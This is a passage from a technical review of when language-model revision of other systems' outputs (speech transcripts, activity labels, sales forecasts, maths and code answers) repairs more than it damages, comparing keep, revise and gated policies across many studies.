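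The benefit over never revising is small and depends on how the scores are calculated. Hernandez and colleagues tried twelve methods, and 10.58 is the best result on TORGO. Five of the other methods did worse than keeping every transcript, including one that got 11.37 on TORGO but did best on the other two test sets. The protection against over-editing is much more reliable, since even the worst method got 12.56, far below the words-only model's 20.01.

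The scores seem to have had more effect on how often the model edited than on how good its edits were. On the individual speech, it tried to correct 53.3% of the low-confidence sentences and 18.5% of the high-confidence ones. In both groups, about twice as many sentences improved as got worse.

### Asking first whether anything is wrong

Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification*, use neither audio nor confidence scores, and they do no training. Their method puts a general language model through three stages:

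1. The model says whether the sentence contains an error. If it finds none, the program keeps the sentence.
2. Otherwise the model locates the faulty word, works out its pronunciation, lists words that sound similar and picks one. In "he wanted to bread a new generation of bakers", this leads from "bread" to "breed". If the model isn't more confident in the new sentence than in the old one, it tries again, up to a set number of times.
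3. The model checks that the answer has the right format and that it completed every step. If the check fails, the program returns the original sentence.

With GPT-4o as the reviser, the method lowered the error rate on three collections of read speech. On AISHELL-1, a Mandarin collection, the largest drop in character error rate was from 5.17% to 4.06%. The word error rate on English audiobooks fell less, for example from 3.82% to 3.64% on clear recordings.

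Fang and colleagues also added the parts one at a time, using DeepSeek-V2, a model from 2024, on AISHELL-1.

| | Character error rate | Of which insertions |
|---|---|---|
| Always keep | 5.06 | 0.12 |
| Plain request to correct | 53.10 | 38.76 |
| With error detection first | 8.19 | 2.10 |
| With the pronunciation steps | 7.05 | 0.68 |
| With repeated attempts | 4.89 | 0.27 |
| With the final check | 4.69 | 0.20 |

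Given the plain request, the models made the transcripts much worse, mainly by adding text. They put stray phrases before their answers, repeated a word over and over, or continued a passage from a novel. Detection removed more than nine-tenths of that harm by keeping most sentences away from the reviser, but on its own it still left the transcripts worse than the always-keep baseline. The method beat that baseline only once the model could reject its own attempts.

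The full method flagged 2,043 sentences and changed 1,568. Of the changed sentences, 383 went from wrong to right and 98 from right to wrong, while most of the others contained errors both before and after. The method is therefore better than never revising as long as one damaged sentence counts for less than about four repaired ones. It used more than three times as many tokens as the plain request.

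The detector in this method reads the same text as the reviser, so it catches only errors that make a sentence look odd. Nothing in the text would mark "loss of hearing" as an error if the speaker had said "loss of hair". A newer design, *Training-Free Contextual ASR via SpeechLLM-Based Error-Aware Selective Retrieval* (2026), uses a language model that accepts speech to locate likely errors in specialist terms. The system looks up relevant vocabulary only when needed, and the model then transcribes the recording again with those terms supplied.

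### Telling a reviser to be careful and giving it evidence

An instruction to be careful can make a reviser edit less, but it doesn't help the reviser find the errors. *Aligning ASR Evaluation with Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) prompted GPT-4 to make minimal changes without needless rephrasing, but GPT-4 still sometimes invented content and made transcripts worse. Gemini's text-only prompt included an instruction to leave doubtful fragments alone, but Gemini may not have treated "loss of hearing" as doubtful.

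*Speech-Hands* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how prompt wording affects a model's choice between its own transcript and another recogniser's. The model was Qwen2.5-Omni, which accepts audio. When the prompt favoured its own transcript, it chose that transcript in 83% of cases where it was the better one and 71% of cases where it was the worse one. When the prompt favoured the other system, those figures fell to 35% and 14%. The wording mostly changed how often the model chose its own transcript, and had much less effect on whether it did so at the right times.

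Access to the audio was not enough by itself either. Wan and colleagues fine-tuned the same model to produce a corrected transcript from the audio and five candidate transcripts by Whisper. Its average word error rate was between 8.4% and 9.1% with every prompt they tried, worse than Whisper alone (7.17%) or Qwen alone (7.33%). The prompts that stressed the audio gave the worst results.

Training the model on the decision itself helped. For each training clip, the team recorded which transcript was most accurate: the model's own, Whisper's, or a new one based on both. The model learned to output its choice before writing anything else, and WER fell to 6.67%. It chose to write a new transcript for at most 2.3% of the test clips from any collection, so nearly all of the benefit came from choosing well between the two existing ones. GECToR, the grammar corrector, learned "keep" as a label in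 a similar way.

Evidence can also come from outside the recording. In *RECOVER*, Kumar and Sachdeva (2026) gave GPT-4o mini a list of the people, companies and products likely to come up in earnings calls. The model could replace a phrase only with a similarly spelled one from the list. WER on names fell from 15.88% to 11.40%, and the system changed 0.21% of all words. A plain prompt with the same list did slightly better on names, at 10.60%, but it changed 5.85% of the words and dropped far more of the speakers' other words. Cutting the list to a quarter of its length removed most of the gain on names but left overall WER almost unchanged. A name missing from the list leaves an error uncorrected but adds no new one. Overall WER was still 12.34% without revision, 12.48% with RECOVER and 12.55% with the plain prompt, so neither system beat the always-keep baseline.

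Some instructions do give the model evidence. In *Voice Memory for Agentic Speech Recognition*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model study its scored mistakes and write rules for itself, keeping a change to the rules only if it improved results on held-out examples. Many of the rules call for restraint, such as keeping the recogniser's exact word. Others record local conventions that the model could not have learned from a general warning to be careful, such as writing "dollars" after an amount instead of a dollar sign before it.

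On financial news, the rules cut the share of edits that broke a correct word from 64% to 35%. WER was 4.9% with no revision, 5.8% with free revision and 4.3% with the rules. On clear audiobook recordings, WER was 1.8% with no revision, 2.4% with free revision and 1.9% with the rules, so leaving every transcript alone was still the best policy.

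## Revising the outputs of sensors' classifiers and numerical forecasters

A language model that revises predictions from sensor data or sales figures can have more evidence than the model that made them. The base predictor is a specialised statistical model that reads only signals or numbers, and the language model adds context in words, such as a news report or a description of someone's daily routine. When a language model tidies a transcript, by contrast, it usually has less evidence than the speech recogniser had.

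Psychologists studied the human version of this problem long ago. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl imagined a formula that gives a high probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who learns that the professor has just broken a leg should overrule the formula, because the fact is certain, its effect is nearly certain, and the formula doesn't account for it. Few reasons for overruling a formula are that good. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who were free to override a formula found too many exceptions, and that their wrong overrides outnumbered their right ones.

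### Activity labels in a smart home

Smart homes use motion detectors and contact sensors on doors and cupboards to infer what a resident is doing, for example to monitor the person's health. A typical recogniser assigns an activity label to a short run of sensor events. If someone is working at the dining table, it may label the activity "eating".

*TRACE* (Shi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) adds a language model that reviews an activity recogniser's labels. For each minute, the model receives the recogniser's label and a summary of where the resident was and what they touched. It can also receive the usual times and places of the resident's common activities. It proposes a label for each minute, then revises the labels over longer stretches by merging fragments and reconsidering activities that don't suit the time of day.

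To find out how much the routine matters, the team tested three versions on Orange4Home, a set of recordings from a home with one resident. One version had no routine, one the true routine, and one a plausible but false routine. The false routine, for example, moved the afternoon nap to the morning and swapped the usual times for computer work and television. The table gives repair and damage rates as percentages.

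| | Repair: none / false / true routine | Damage: none / false / true routine |
|---|---|---|
| All activities | 17.9 / 17.1 / 19.2 | 0.94 / 0.72 / 0.74 |
| Washing the dishes | 7.1 / 7.8 / 7.8 | 34.9 / 22.5 / 22.1 |
| Reading | 5.4 / 7.5 / 12.6 | 28.7 / 17.8 / 10.5 |
| Using the sink | 14.3 / 13.5 / 13.5 | 21.8 / 22.6 / 22.6 |
| Napping | 34.9 / 36.5 / 29.5 | 13.2 / 13.3 / 15.2 |
| Eating | 8.5 / 8.5 / 8.5 | 3.5 / 4.1 / 7.8 |
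| Computing | 0.3 / 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.50 / 0.44 / 0.43 |

Overall, the model changed fewer than 1% of the correct labels to wrong ones. With the true routine, revision at these rates raises accuracy unless the recogniser is already right more than about 96% of the time, the limit given by the break-even condition.

The overall damage rate is low, but the model seriously damaged the labels for some activities. Without a routine, it spoiled more than a third of the correct dishwashing labels and more than a quarter of the correct reading labels. Weighting all 18 labels equally gives an average damage rate of 8.6%, about nine times the overall rate. Most of the correct labels must therefore belong to activities such as computing, which the model almost never changed. Preserving those labels would do little for a service that reminds someone to wash up. A simple gate that barred the model from changing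 any "washing the dishes" label would prevent all the damage to correct dishwashing labels, but it would also keep that label wherever the recogniser had mistaken another activity for dishwashing.

The true routine helped with reading, where repairs more than doubled and damage fell by nearly two-thirds, but hurt with eating, where damage doubled. Across all activities, the false routine reduced damage as much as the true one did. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the model treating the routine as weak evidence that sensor readings can outweigh. That protects the resident on an unusual day but limits how much a correct routine can help. The true routine raised the repair rate by only 1.3 points over no routine, and the rate's standard deviation across the three test periods was about 13 points.

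TRACE as a whole helped most where TDOST, the recogniser it builds on, was weak. In the Milan home, accuracy rose from 14.7% with TDOST to 54.0% with TRACE. In the Aruba home, it fell from 86.9% to 85.9%, so keeping TDOST's labels would have been slightly better. On Orange4Home, it rose from 76.6% to 95.1%. Repairing a fifth of the errors could not produce a gain that large, so this comparison and the one in the table must have started from different labels.

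Shi and colleagues also had two members of the research team each live in a test apartment for about a day. On a measure that combines precision and recall, the recogniser scored 34.2 and the full system scored 80.2, which fell to 71.6 when the routine was removed. The routine made the most difference for work, an activity the system never recognised without it. But the language model also had readings from a watch that the recogniser did not use, so part of the gain came from an extra sensor.

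### Planners who adjust sales forecasts

In many companies, a computer forecasts sales and planners then adjust the forecast. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*. The adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of the companies. Large adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often made the forecast worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests that planners were optimistic about sales.

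The result for adjustment size fits the broken-leg case. A planner who knows that a big promotion starts next week has a reason to change the forecast a lot, while one who adds 2% probably has no new information. A seemingly conservative rule that allowed only small changes would have kept the worst adjustments and blocked the best. These planners would do better to leave the forecast alone unless they had a reason to change it substantially.

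### Accepting part of a revision

An activity label must be either kept or replaced, because nothing lies halfway between eating and working. A forecast is a number, so a system can also move it part of the way towards the revision:

final forecast = base forecast + w × (revised forecast − base forecast)

A weight w of 0 keeps the base forecast, and a weight of 1 accepts the revision in full. Values in between shrink the revision towards the base forecast.

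Suppose a shop's forecasting model predicts sales of 100 boxes of ice cream. A language model reads a heat warning and raises the forecast to 160, and the shop sells 120. The base forecast is off by 20 and the revision by 40, so a perfect gate that can only accept or reject the revision would keep the base forecast. But giving each forecast a weight of 0.5 yields 130, which is off by only 10. The revision was in the right direction but too large, so applying part of it is more accurate than accepting or rejecting it outright.

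Over many forecasts, the weight that minimises the average squared error is:

w* = average of [(outcome − base) × (revision − base)] / average of (revision − base)²

Accepting every revision in full beats keeping every base forecast only if w* is above 0.5. If w* is between 0 and 0.5, full revision does harm but a small enough part of each revision still helps. Partial revision can therefore help as long as the reviser tends to move forecasts in the right direction, with larger moves counting for more. A developer can estimate w* from past forecasts, and the planners' record suggests estimating it separately for upward and downward changes.

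Repair and damage rates are also less informative for continuous outputs, because a small improvement counts the same as a large one. A reviser can improve most forecasts and still raise the average error if it worsens the others by enough.

### Letting the language model rewrite the numbers

The base predictor is now often a time-series foundation model, such as Google's TimesFM or Amazon's Chronos. These models are trained on a large collection of time series and can forecast a new one without further training. Most cannot read text.

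Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-Training Recipes for Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting*, gave eight language models a TimesFM-2.5 forecast, the past values and some written context, such as dated news events, and asked for a revised forecast of the next 12 values. Every test forecast began after 30 January 2025, after the models' training data ended. They also averaged TimesFM's forecast with one that a language model made without access to it, which is the same as setting w to 0.5.

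The table shows errors relative to a forecast that repeats the last seasonal cycle, so lower is better. The last two columns cover 11 variables that the team held out of its own training.

| | Absolute error, 88 variables | Squared error, 88 variables | Absolute error, 11 variables | Squared error, 11 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep (TimesFM-2.5) | 0.788 | 0.729 | 0.777 | 0.673 |
| GPT-5 revises | 0.783 | 0.725 | 0.836 | 0.737 |
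| Gemini 3.1 Pro revises | 0.949 | 9.375 | 0.787 | 0.659 |
| Average of TimesFM and GPT-5 | 0.760 | 0.791 | 0.769 | 0.660 |
| Average of TimesFM and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.807 | 2.715 | 0.742 | 0.637 |
| Trained Gemma 3 4B revises | 0.738 | 0.638 | 0.746 | 0.597 |

Without training, only GPT-5 beat the unrevised forecasts on the 88 variables, by less than 1%, and it did worse than TimesFM on the other 11. Gemini 3.1 Pro's squared error on the 88 variables was almost 13 times TimesFM's, but its absolute error was only a fifth higher, so a few very large errors probably caused most of the difference in squared error.

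Averaging reduced this kind of harm without removing it. On the 11 held-out variables, averaging TimesFM's forecast with either language model's gave a better forecast than either one alone. On the 88 variables, averaging with GPT-5 lowered the absolute error but raised the squared error, because GPT-5's very bad forecasts still caused large errors at half weight. The experiment did not include averaging TimesFM's forecast with a revision of that forecast, which would test shrinking more directly.

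The team also generated five revisions of each test forecast and counted how many improved on TimesFM. All five did for 35% of the forecasts, and none did for 29%. By these counts, about 53% of the revisions were improvements. But when Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the model that wrote the team's training examples, revised the same kind of forecast, it raised the average absolute error from 0.788 to 0.820 and quadrupled the squared error. A gate based on how often this reviser helped would have let it revise every forecast.

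Training made Gemma 3 4B, a small model, a much better reviser. After training on examples that included forecasts to leave alone, it beat TimesFM on all four measures. It left the base forecast unchanged in 21.8% of cases on the 88 variables and 17.5% on the others. It tended to keep the forecast when the written context was shorter, the nearest event was further away in time and the past values were smoother. These are sensible reasons to keep a forecast, though the average differences between kept and revised cases were modest.

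A system can also restrict how the model edits. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) describes one version in which the model writes new values and another in which it must adjust the forecast through predefined functions. The agent in *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) chooses from a set of valid actions and records each accepted change with the evidence for it. A planner could then check the reason for a single adjustment instead of comparing the original and revised forecasts.

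### Choosing among the forecaster's own proposals

*LLM as Forecasting Planner* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) has a numerical forecaster produce all the forecast values and uses a language model to evaluate them. The forecaster proposes eight ways the series might continue over the next stretch of time, and the language model decides whether the text is relevant to that stretch. If it is, the language model ranks the proposals. If not, it abstains and the system picks one at random, as the forecaster would have done by itself. The forecaster then completes the series, and the language model scores how well the result fits the text, from 0 to 9. The system repeats this process 64 times, searching more often along the paths that scored well.

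The team tested the method with four small language models and two forecasters on two benchmarks. It matched or beat the unrevised forecaster in all 16 combinations. The gains were modest on Context is Key, a benchmark whose texts contain information that the past values lack. With Qwen2.5-7B, the error fell from 0.274 to 0.260 for Chronos and from 0.254 to 0.245 for TimesFM. Without the ranking step, the errors were 0.284 and 0.260, worse than with no revision, so the model's reading of the text mattered.

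The gains on the other benchmark, Time-MMD, look much larger but are harder to credit to the text. Chronos's squared error fell from 1.883 to 0.744, but the unrevised baseline was a single random sample from the forecaster, while the new method returned a forecast near the middle of 64 samples. A central forecast usually has a lower squared error than a random one, even without using the text. With TimesFM, removing the ranking step lowered the error from 0.772 to 0.751. Comparing the method with the median of the forecaster's own samples would better show what the language model added.

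Selection protects against absurd values. Nguyen and colleagues found that language models writing their own forecasts made their worst errors by mistaking the scale or unit, such as by treating a percentage as a count. A planner's large adjustment often reflected real information, but a language model's may reflect this kind of mistake. Selection also limits the harm from irrelevant text. When sentences from other tasks were mixed into the context, the error with selection changed by about 2%, compared with 20% to 29% for two methods in which the language model wrote the numbers.

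The same restriction prevents the method from handling a broken leg. If a factory closes tomorrow and none of the forecaster's proposals falls to zero, the language model has no correct forecast to choose. On Context is Key, where lower scores are better, Qwen2.5-7B did clearly better when it reasoned step by step and wrote the forecast itself (0.220) than when it selected one. But the other three models scored between 0.322 and 0.593 when they wrote their own forecasts, all worse than either unrevised forecaster. Rewriting is therefore the better choice only with a model that has already done well at it in tests.

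### Building the correction into the forecaster

*Pythia* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) corrects a numerical estimate before it becomes a forecast. The system first uses past numbers to estimate the future as a list of internal values. A second component reads descriptions, dated events and related measurements, and adds a correction to those values. Another component turns the result into a forecast. Without any of this context, the correction switches off and the numerical estimate goes through unchanged. A pretrained model converts the text into numbers for the second component, but no language model generates text.

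On MUSE, a benchmark with 29 groups of forecasts, the smallest version had an error of 0.688, compared with 0.734 for the unrevised forecasts of Chronos-2, the model it builds on. Some of this 6% improvement came from additional training. To measure the effect of context, Dai and colleagues trained a slightly larger version with and without it. The error was 0.698 with context and 0.715 without. Context helped in 17 of the 29 groups, but several groups of finance and healthcare forecasts were better without it.

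These results do not test the off switch, because every forecast in the benchmark came with at least a description. The switch turns off correction only when context is missing. If the context is an irrelevant news story, correction stays on, and the system depends on its training to keep the correction small.

*TSFM Meets LLM* (Ram, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to learning how far to shrink a revision. Qwen3-4B reads the text and makes five forecasts. Chronos-2 receives their median and a measure of how much they vary at each step, and learns from past cases how much weight to give them. The weight can therefore differ between forecasts and between weeks within the same forecast.

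Across 30 datasets, the average absolute error was 0.745 for unrevised Chronos-2 and 0.719 for the combined system. Chronos-2 with extra training but no text reached 0.738, so most of the gain seems to come from the text. The measure of disagreement also helped, raising the improvement over numbers-only forecasting from 2.6% to 3.4%.

But the combined system did worse than Chronos-2 alone where the text was unhelpful, and in those cases close agreement among the five forecasts made the results worse still. Forecasts based on the same misleading report can easily agree, and Chronos-2 had learned to give more weight to forecasts that agreed. Ram and colleagues propose a separate check of the text's reliability, which could compare earlier reports with what happened next.

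## Revising with a second model's help in mathematics and code

In mathematics and code, two models usually work from the same problem statement, so the second model can contribute only its own attempt, which may be better or worse than the first model's answer. By contrast, a language model that adjusts a sales forecast may have read news that the forecaster could not.

### Two models help each other with arithmetic

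Reitich tested a second model's help on 500 arithmetic problems, using two open models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral. Each model first answered every problem alone to produce the base outputs. It then answered each problem again with the other model's worked solution in the prompt, but with no instruction to check it.

| | Llama 3.2, helped by Mistral | Mistral, helped by Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always keep | 83.8% | 34.6% |
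| Wrong answers repaired | 32 of 81 (39.5%) | 263 of 327 (80.4%) |
| Right answers damaged | 114 of 419 (27.2%) | 10 of 173 (5.8%) |
| Always revise | 67.4% | 85.2% |
| Repair rate needed to break even | 141% | 3% |
| Perfect-gate ceiling | 90.2% | 87.2% |

Mistral's help damaged 114 of Llama's answers, and Llama had only 81 wrong answers to repair. The break-even repair rate was therefore 114/81, or about 1.41, which no reviser can reach. The help still had some value, because a perfect gate would have raised accuracy to 90.2%.

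In the other direction, Llama's help raised Mistral's accuracy by more than 50 points. But Llama alone had solved 419 of the problems, only seven fewer than Mistral solved with Llama's help, so anyone with access to both models could have just used Llama's answers.

Reitich's code test measured only how often revision broke working programs. Llama 3.2 wrote programs for 960 Python tasks, and 357 of them passed their unit tests. When Llama revised these 357 programs without help, it broke 28. When the prompt also contained material that Mistral had written for the task, it broke 100, including 83 that had survived the revision without help. The test left out the 603 failing programs, where Mistral's material might have led to more repairs. To offset the extra damage, revision with this material would have had to repair at least 72 more of the failing programs, about 12%, than revision without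 help.

### Revising only the groups that should gain

Reitich also tried a gate that decides whether to revise the answers to a whole group of problems. It estimates each group's repair and damage rates from past results, uses the accuracy identity to calculate the expected change in accuracy, and revises the group only if the predicted change is positive.

The arithmetic problems were grouped by how deeply the calculation was nested, from one to five levels. Reitich estimated the rates on two sets of problems and applied the gate to a third, rotating the sets so that each was the test set once. With Mistral helping Llama, the gate predicted a loss at every level and kept every answer. Average accuracy was 84.9%, compared with 64.9% for always revising. Keeping every answer was the right decision, but the always-keep baseline does the same, so the test doesn't show that the gate can pick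 out groups worth revising.

Grouping worked here because the program that generated the problems recorded their nesting level, and the two rates differed between levels. With Llama helping Mistral, Reitich predicted accuracy for test populations with a single nesting level. The predictions were off by an average of 3.8 points when they used that level's own rates and 7.1 points when they used the overall rates.

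GSM8K problems have no such label. In this test, Llama wrote two answers to each of 1,319 problems, and Qwen 2.5 chose between them. The first answer served as the base output. Qwen's choices raised accuracy from 71.8% to 74.0%. Reitich compared six features of the problem text and found that the number of sentences separated the groups best. The resulting gate let Qwen choose on problems of up to five sentences and kept the base answer on the 134 longer ones, where Qwen's choices had lowered accuracy from 53.7% to 51.5%.

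That drop of three problems is the gate's entire advantage over always revising. Reitich also selected the feature, estimated the rates and checked the decisions on the same problems, and so calls the result exploratory. *When Self-Verification Hurts* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same break-even rule to single answers, using a trained estimate of how much of each answer is missing or wrong.

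Listing the base answer first also biased Qwen towards keeping it. In a separate test with four answers to each of 200 problems, Qwen kept the base answer 79% of the time when it came first and 28% when the order was shuffled. Shuffling raised the estimated repair rate from 25.5% to 34.9% and the estimated damage rate from 1.7% to 8.4%. The number of correct final answers fell by five, which could be due to chance.

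### GuardedRepair's checks, one by one

*Guarded Repair for Harm-Aware Post-hoc Replacement of LLM Mathematical Reasoning* (Xia, 2026) describes GuardedRepair, a system that keeps a stored answer unless a replacement passes a series of fixed rules. Xia's stated aim is to repair as many answers as possible while keeping the number of damaged ones below a limit.

In the main test, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had answered 1,261 GSM8K problems correctly and 58 incorrectly. The stronger DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the reviser. GuardedRepair raised accuracy from 95.60% to 96.89% without making any correct answer wrong. The table compares GuardedRepair with versions that lack some or all of its checks.

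| | Repaired | Damaged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep | 0 | 0 | 95.60% |
| Reviser solves every problem afresh | 13 | 47 | 93.03% |
| Reviser solves only flagged problems afresh | 13 | 7 | 96.06% |
| Same, with three attempts and acceptance checks | 12 | 3 | 96.29% |
| GuardedRepair | 17 | 0 | 96.89% |
| GuardedRepair without the calculation check | 15 | 2 | 96.59% |
| GuardedRepair without the quantity check | 14 | 0 | 96.66% |
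| GuardedRepair with a looser rule on omissions | 17 | 0 | 96.89% |

The first guard flags suspicious answers and keeps all the others without calling the reviser. An answer is suspicious if, for example, it contains a false equation or ignores a number in the problem. The guard is a poor error detector, since only 43 of the 508 answers it flagged were wrong. But it still prevented most of the damage from revision. Fresh solutions damaged 47 answers across the whole test but only 7 among the flagged problems, and they repaired 13 either way. The other 15 wrong answers never reached the reviser, though the equal number of repairs suggests that the reviser would have fixed few of them.

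For each flagged problem, the reviser receives the original solution and a hint about the suspected fault, and makes up to three attempts. The program accepts the first attempt that passes every remaining check. One check rejects attempts that arrive at the original answer, which prevents no repairs. Such attempts were very common, accounting for 156 of the 171 decision patterns in Xia's log. In only 8 patterns did the guards reject a changed answer, so the system often kept the stored answer because the reviser had reached it again. A format check also rejects attempts that are too long or that discuss the prompt, but none of the experiments isolates its effect.

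The calculation check requires the final answer to follow from a written calculation, such as "276/12 = 23". A statement like "Time saved = 64" fails because the model may have copied the number from the problem. Without this check, the system damaged two answers and repaired two fewer. A stricter check can increase repairs because rejecting a bad first attempt gives the reviser another chance.

The quantity check looks for signs that a solution misrepresents a relation in the problem, for instance by failing to multiply where the problem says "each". Removing it caused no damage, but repairs fell from 17 to 14 and accepted revisions from 20 to 16. Removing a filter can't reduce the number of revisions accepted from the same set of attempts, so something else must have differed between the two runs. The check also blocked a correct answer to a problem about a daily calorie deficit because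 it still flagged one of the quantities as doubtful. Xia examined 50 of its warnings about the original solutions and judged only 6 to be clear risks.

The omission rule blocks some replacements that may have left out a number given in the problem. Loosening it allowed two more replacements, which neither fixed a wrong answer nor broke a correct one.

The reviser produced a right answer to 25 of the 58 problems that V4-Flash had got wrong, but the acceptance checks together rejected 8 of those 25 answers. If the checks had accepted every right answer and rejected every wrong one on the same attempts, accuracy would have been 97.5%.

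Xia ran the system three more times on the same stored answers. It repaired 19, 13 and 12 answers and damaged 0, 1 and 2, respectively. Removing any single acceptance check gave results within that range, so these experiments can't establish how much each check contributes. Flagging reduced the number of damaged answers from 47 to 7, a drop too large for this variation to explain, so it is the only guard with a clearly demonstrated benefit.

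### Correcting the draft or solving the problem again

A reviser can turn a wrong answer into a right one without using the draft. In *Revision or Re-Solving?*, Ning, Li and Yu (2026) separate the possible sources of a gain by testing four conditions: the base predictor alone, the reviser alone, the reviser with an empty draft, and the reviser with the real draft. For multiple-choice questions, the empty draft contains two generic reasons and an arbitrary answer letter. For code, it is a valid Python outline that does nothing.

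The total gain is then the sum of three differences:

- re-solving: reviser alone − base predictor alone
- scaffold: reviser with the empty draft − reviser alone
- content: reviser with the real draft − reviser with the empty draft

The tests were GPQA (graduate-level science questions), HLE (expert questions from many fields) and LiveCodeBench (competitive programming). In each row of the table, the first model wrote the draft and the stronger second model revised it. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

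| | Base predictor alone | Reviser alone | Empty draft | Real draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite → GPT-5-mini | 61.6 | 76.3 | 74.7 | 79.3 |
| GPQA, GPT-4o-mini → Gemini 3 Flash | 33.3 | 89.9 | 90.4 | 87.4 |
| HLE, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite → GPT-5-mini | 12.6 | 17.5 | 18.4 | 20.2 |
| HLE, GPT-4o-mini → Gemini 3 Flash | 11.3 | 41.7 | 39.9 | 37.5 |
| LiveCodeBench, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite → GPT-5-mini | 50.6 | 61.1 | 87.0 | 83.9 |
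| LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o-mini → Gemini 3 Flash | 28.5 | 43.1 | 86.0 | 78.1 |

On the multiple-choice tests, most of the gain came from re-solving the problems. GPT-5-mini repaired 51 of 76 wrong GPQA answers and damaged 16 of 122 right ones, but it also solved 38 of the 51 problems it repaired without seeing a draft. In all four multiple-choice rows, the effect of the draft's content was too small to distinguish from chance.

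The HLE results also show that revision can raise a weak base predictor's accuracy even when it damages most of the right answers. GPT-5-mini repaired 71 of the 394 wrong answers and damaged 37 of the 57 right ones, many of which were probably lucky guesses.

On code problems, an outline that did nothing raised GPT-5-mini's score from 61.1% to 87.0%, and a real draft raised it less. Ning and colleagues suggest that the outline prompts the model to write a complete program that handles input and output properly, while a weak draft ties it to fragile choices. The draft's content lowered the score by 0.6 points on easy problems and 5.1 on hard ones. Compared only with the reviser working alone, the real draft would have seemed to add almost 23 points, although its content was harmful. That comparison is therefore fair only if the reviser working alone has a prompt that suits the task.

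When Ning and colleagues swapped the roles, the strong model's drafts helped the weaker reviser. GPT-4o-mini scored 30.8% on GPQA with an empty draft and 57.6% with Gemini 3 Flash's draft. But those drafts were right 89.9% of the time, so keeping them all unchanged would have scored far higher.

### Why the reviser alone is a necessary baseline

Comparing revision only with always keeping the draft gives revision credit for gains the reviser could have made by answering without the draft. Zhang and Shrestha (2026), in *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, measured how much this matters. They formed 48 pairs from 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and had each model in a pair revise the other's answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge, code or reasoning.

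When Qwen3-8B revised Llama-3.1-8B's mathematics answers, accuracy rose by 33.2 points, but Qwen3-8B alone was 6.4 points more accurate than the revised answers. Of the 96 combinations of base predictor and reviser, only 9 beat the stronger of the two models working alone.

The main reason was that revisers tended to follow the draft. For example, one question amounts to counting the primes up to 31, but Llama-3.1-8B listed them only as far as 29 and answered 10. Qwen3-8B gave the correct answer, 11, when it worked alone. When it revised Llama's solution, it wrote the correct upper limit but copied the list that stopped at 29 and answered 10. Across all the tests, when only the reviser could solve a question alone, the final answer was right 40% of the time if the reviser was the stronger model and 17% if it was the weaker one. When these models reviewed their own correct answers, they kept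 more than 90% of them, so the second pass alone explains little of the loss.

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, found the same effect when they put wrong solutions into the prompts of 11 reasoning models. GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on a set of number puzzles fell from 77.3% to 56.9%, and its new solutions resembled the wrong one in structure. Telling models that the solution was wrong did not generally remove the effect. The effect was much weaker in the strongest models tested. GPT-5 lost at most about six points on any of four mathematics contests, and Gemini 3 Pro lost at most about four.

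In Zhang and Shrestha's counts, averaged over the four subjects, the stronger model corrected about 23% of the weaker model's wrong answers and made about 7% of its right answers wrong. The weaker model also made about 7% of the stronger model's right answers wrong, but corrected only about 7% of its wrong ones. The weaker model was the reviser in eight of the nine combinations that beat the stronger model. These combinations differed from the harmful ones in how well they preserved right answers. Among closely matched pairs, when only the stronger model could solve a question alone, its answer survived revision 92% of the time in the successful combinations and 72% of the time in the harmful ones. Revisers in the two groups contributed right answers of their own at nearly the same rate.

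Letting both models answer independently and then choosing one answer worked better than revision. Zhang and Shrestha trained a small classifier to choose, using signals such as each model's token probabilities. Its choices were 1.2 points more accurate than the stronger model alone and 2.7 to 4.2 points more accurate than revision, with less computation. But the classifier had to be trained on questions with known answers. Picking the answer with the higher average token probability instead was 3.7 points less accurate than the stronger model alone.

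GuardedRepair's result on GSM8K meets this standard, since the reviser alone scored only 93.03%. That is surprisingly low for the stronger model. The repair prompt allowed at most four short steps, and a similar limit on the fresh solutions could have lowered its score. Xia also reports a rise from 78.4% to 87.6% on ASDiv, another set of word problems, with a Qwen2.5 model of only 1.5 billion parameters as the base predictor. Xia ran the fresh-solution baseline only on GSM8K, so the ASDiv gain may largely reflect the reviser's greater strength.

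The same issue arises with much stronger models. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 revised each other's solutions to 116 programming problems without running the code. Claude repaired 26 of GPT-5.5's 33 failing programs and broke 5 of its 83 working ones, which raised the pass rate from 71.6% to 89.7%. Claude alone passed 91.4%, at about half the cost. When GPT-5.5 revised Claude's programs, it repaired 3 of the 10 failing ones and broke 13 of the 106 working ones, which lowered the pass rate from 91.4% to 82.8%.

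A perfect gate would have reached 94.0% in either direction, so each model could fix some programs that the other could not. The prompt let the reviser return a correct program unchanged but didn't include a separate step for deciding whether to intervene. Xiang and colleagues suggest adding one, with an instruction to preserve the original program's structure when in doubt. In one of the failures they examined, GPT-5.5 discarded a working method for computing medians and wrote a new one that failed the tests.

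## Self-revision compared under three policies: keep, revise, or decide case by case

In intrinsic self-correction, a model revises its own answer without outside feedback. It receives the problem again along with its answer, and has to find any mistake using the same knowledge that produced it. This method needs only another prompt, so a developer can add it to almost any system.

### The 2023 result and its totals

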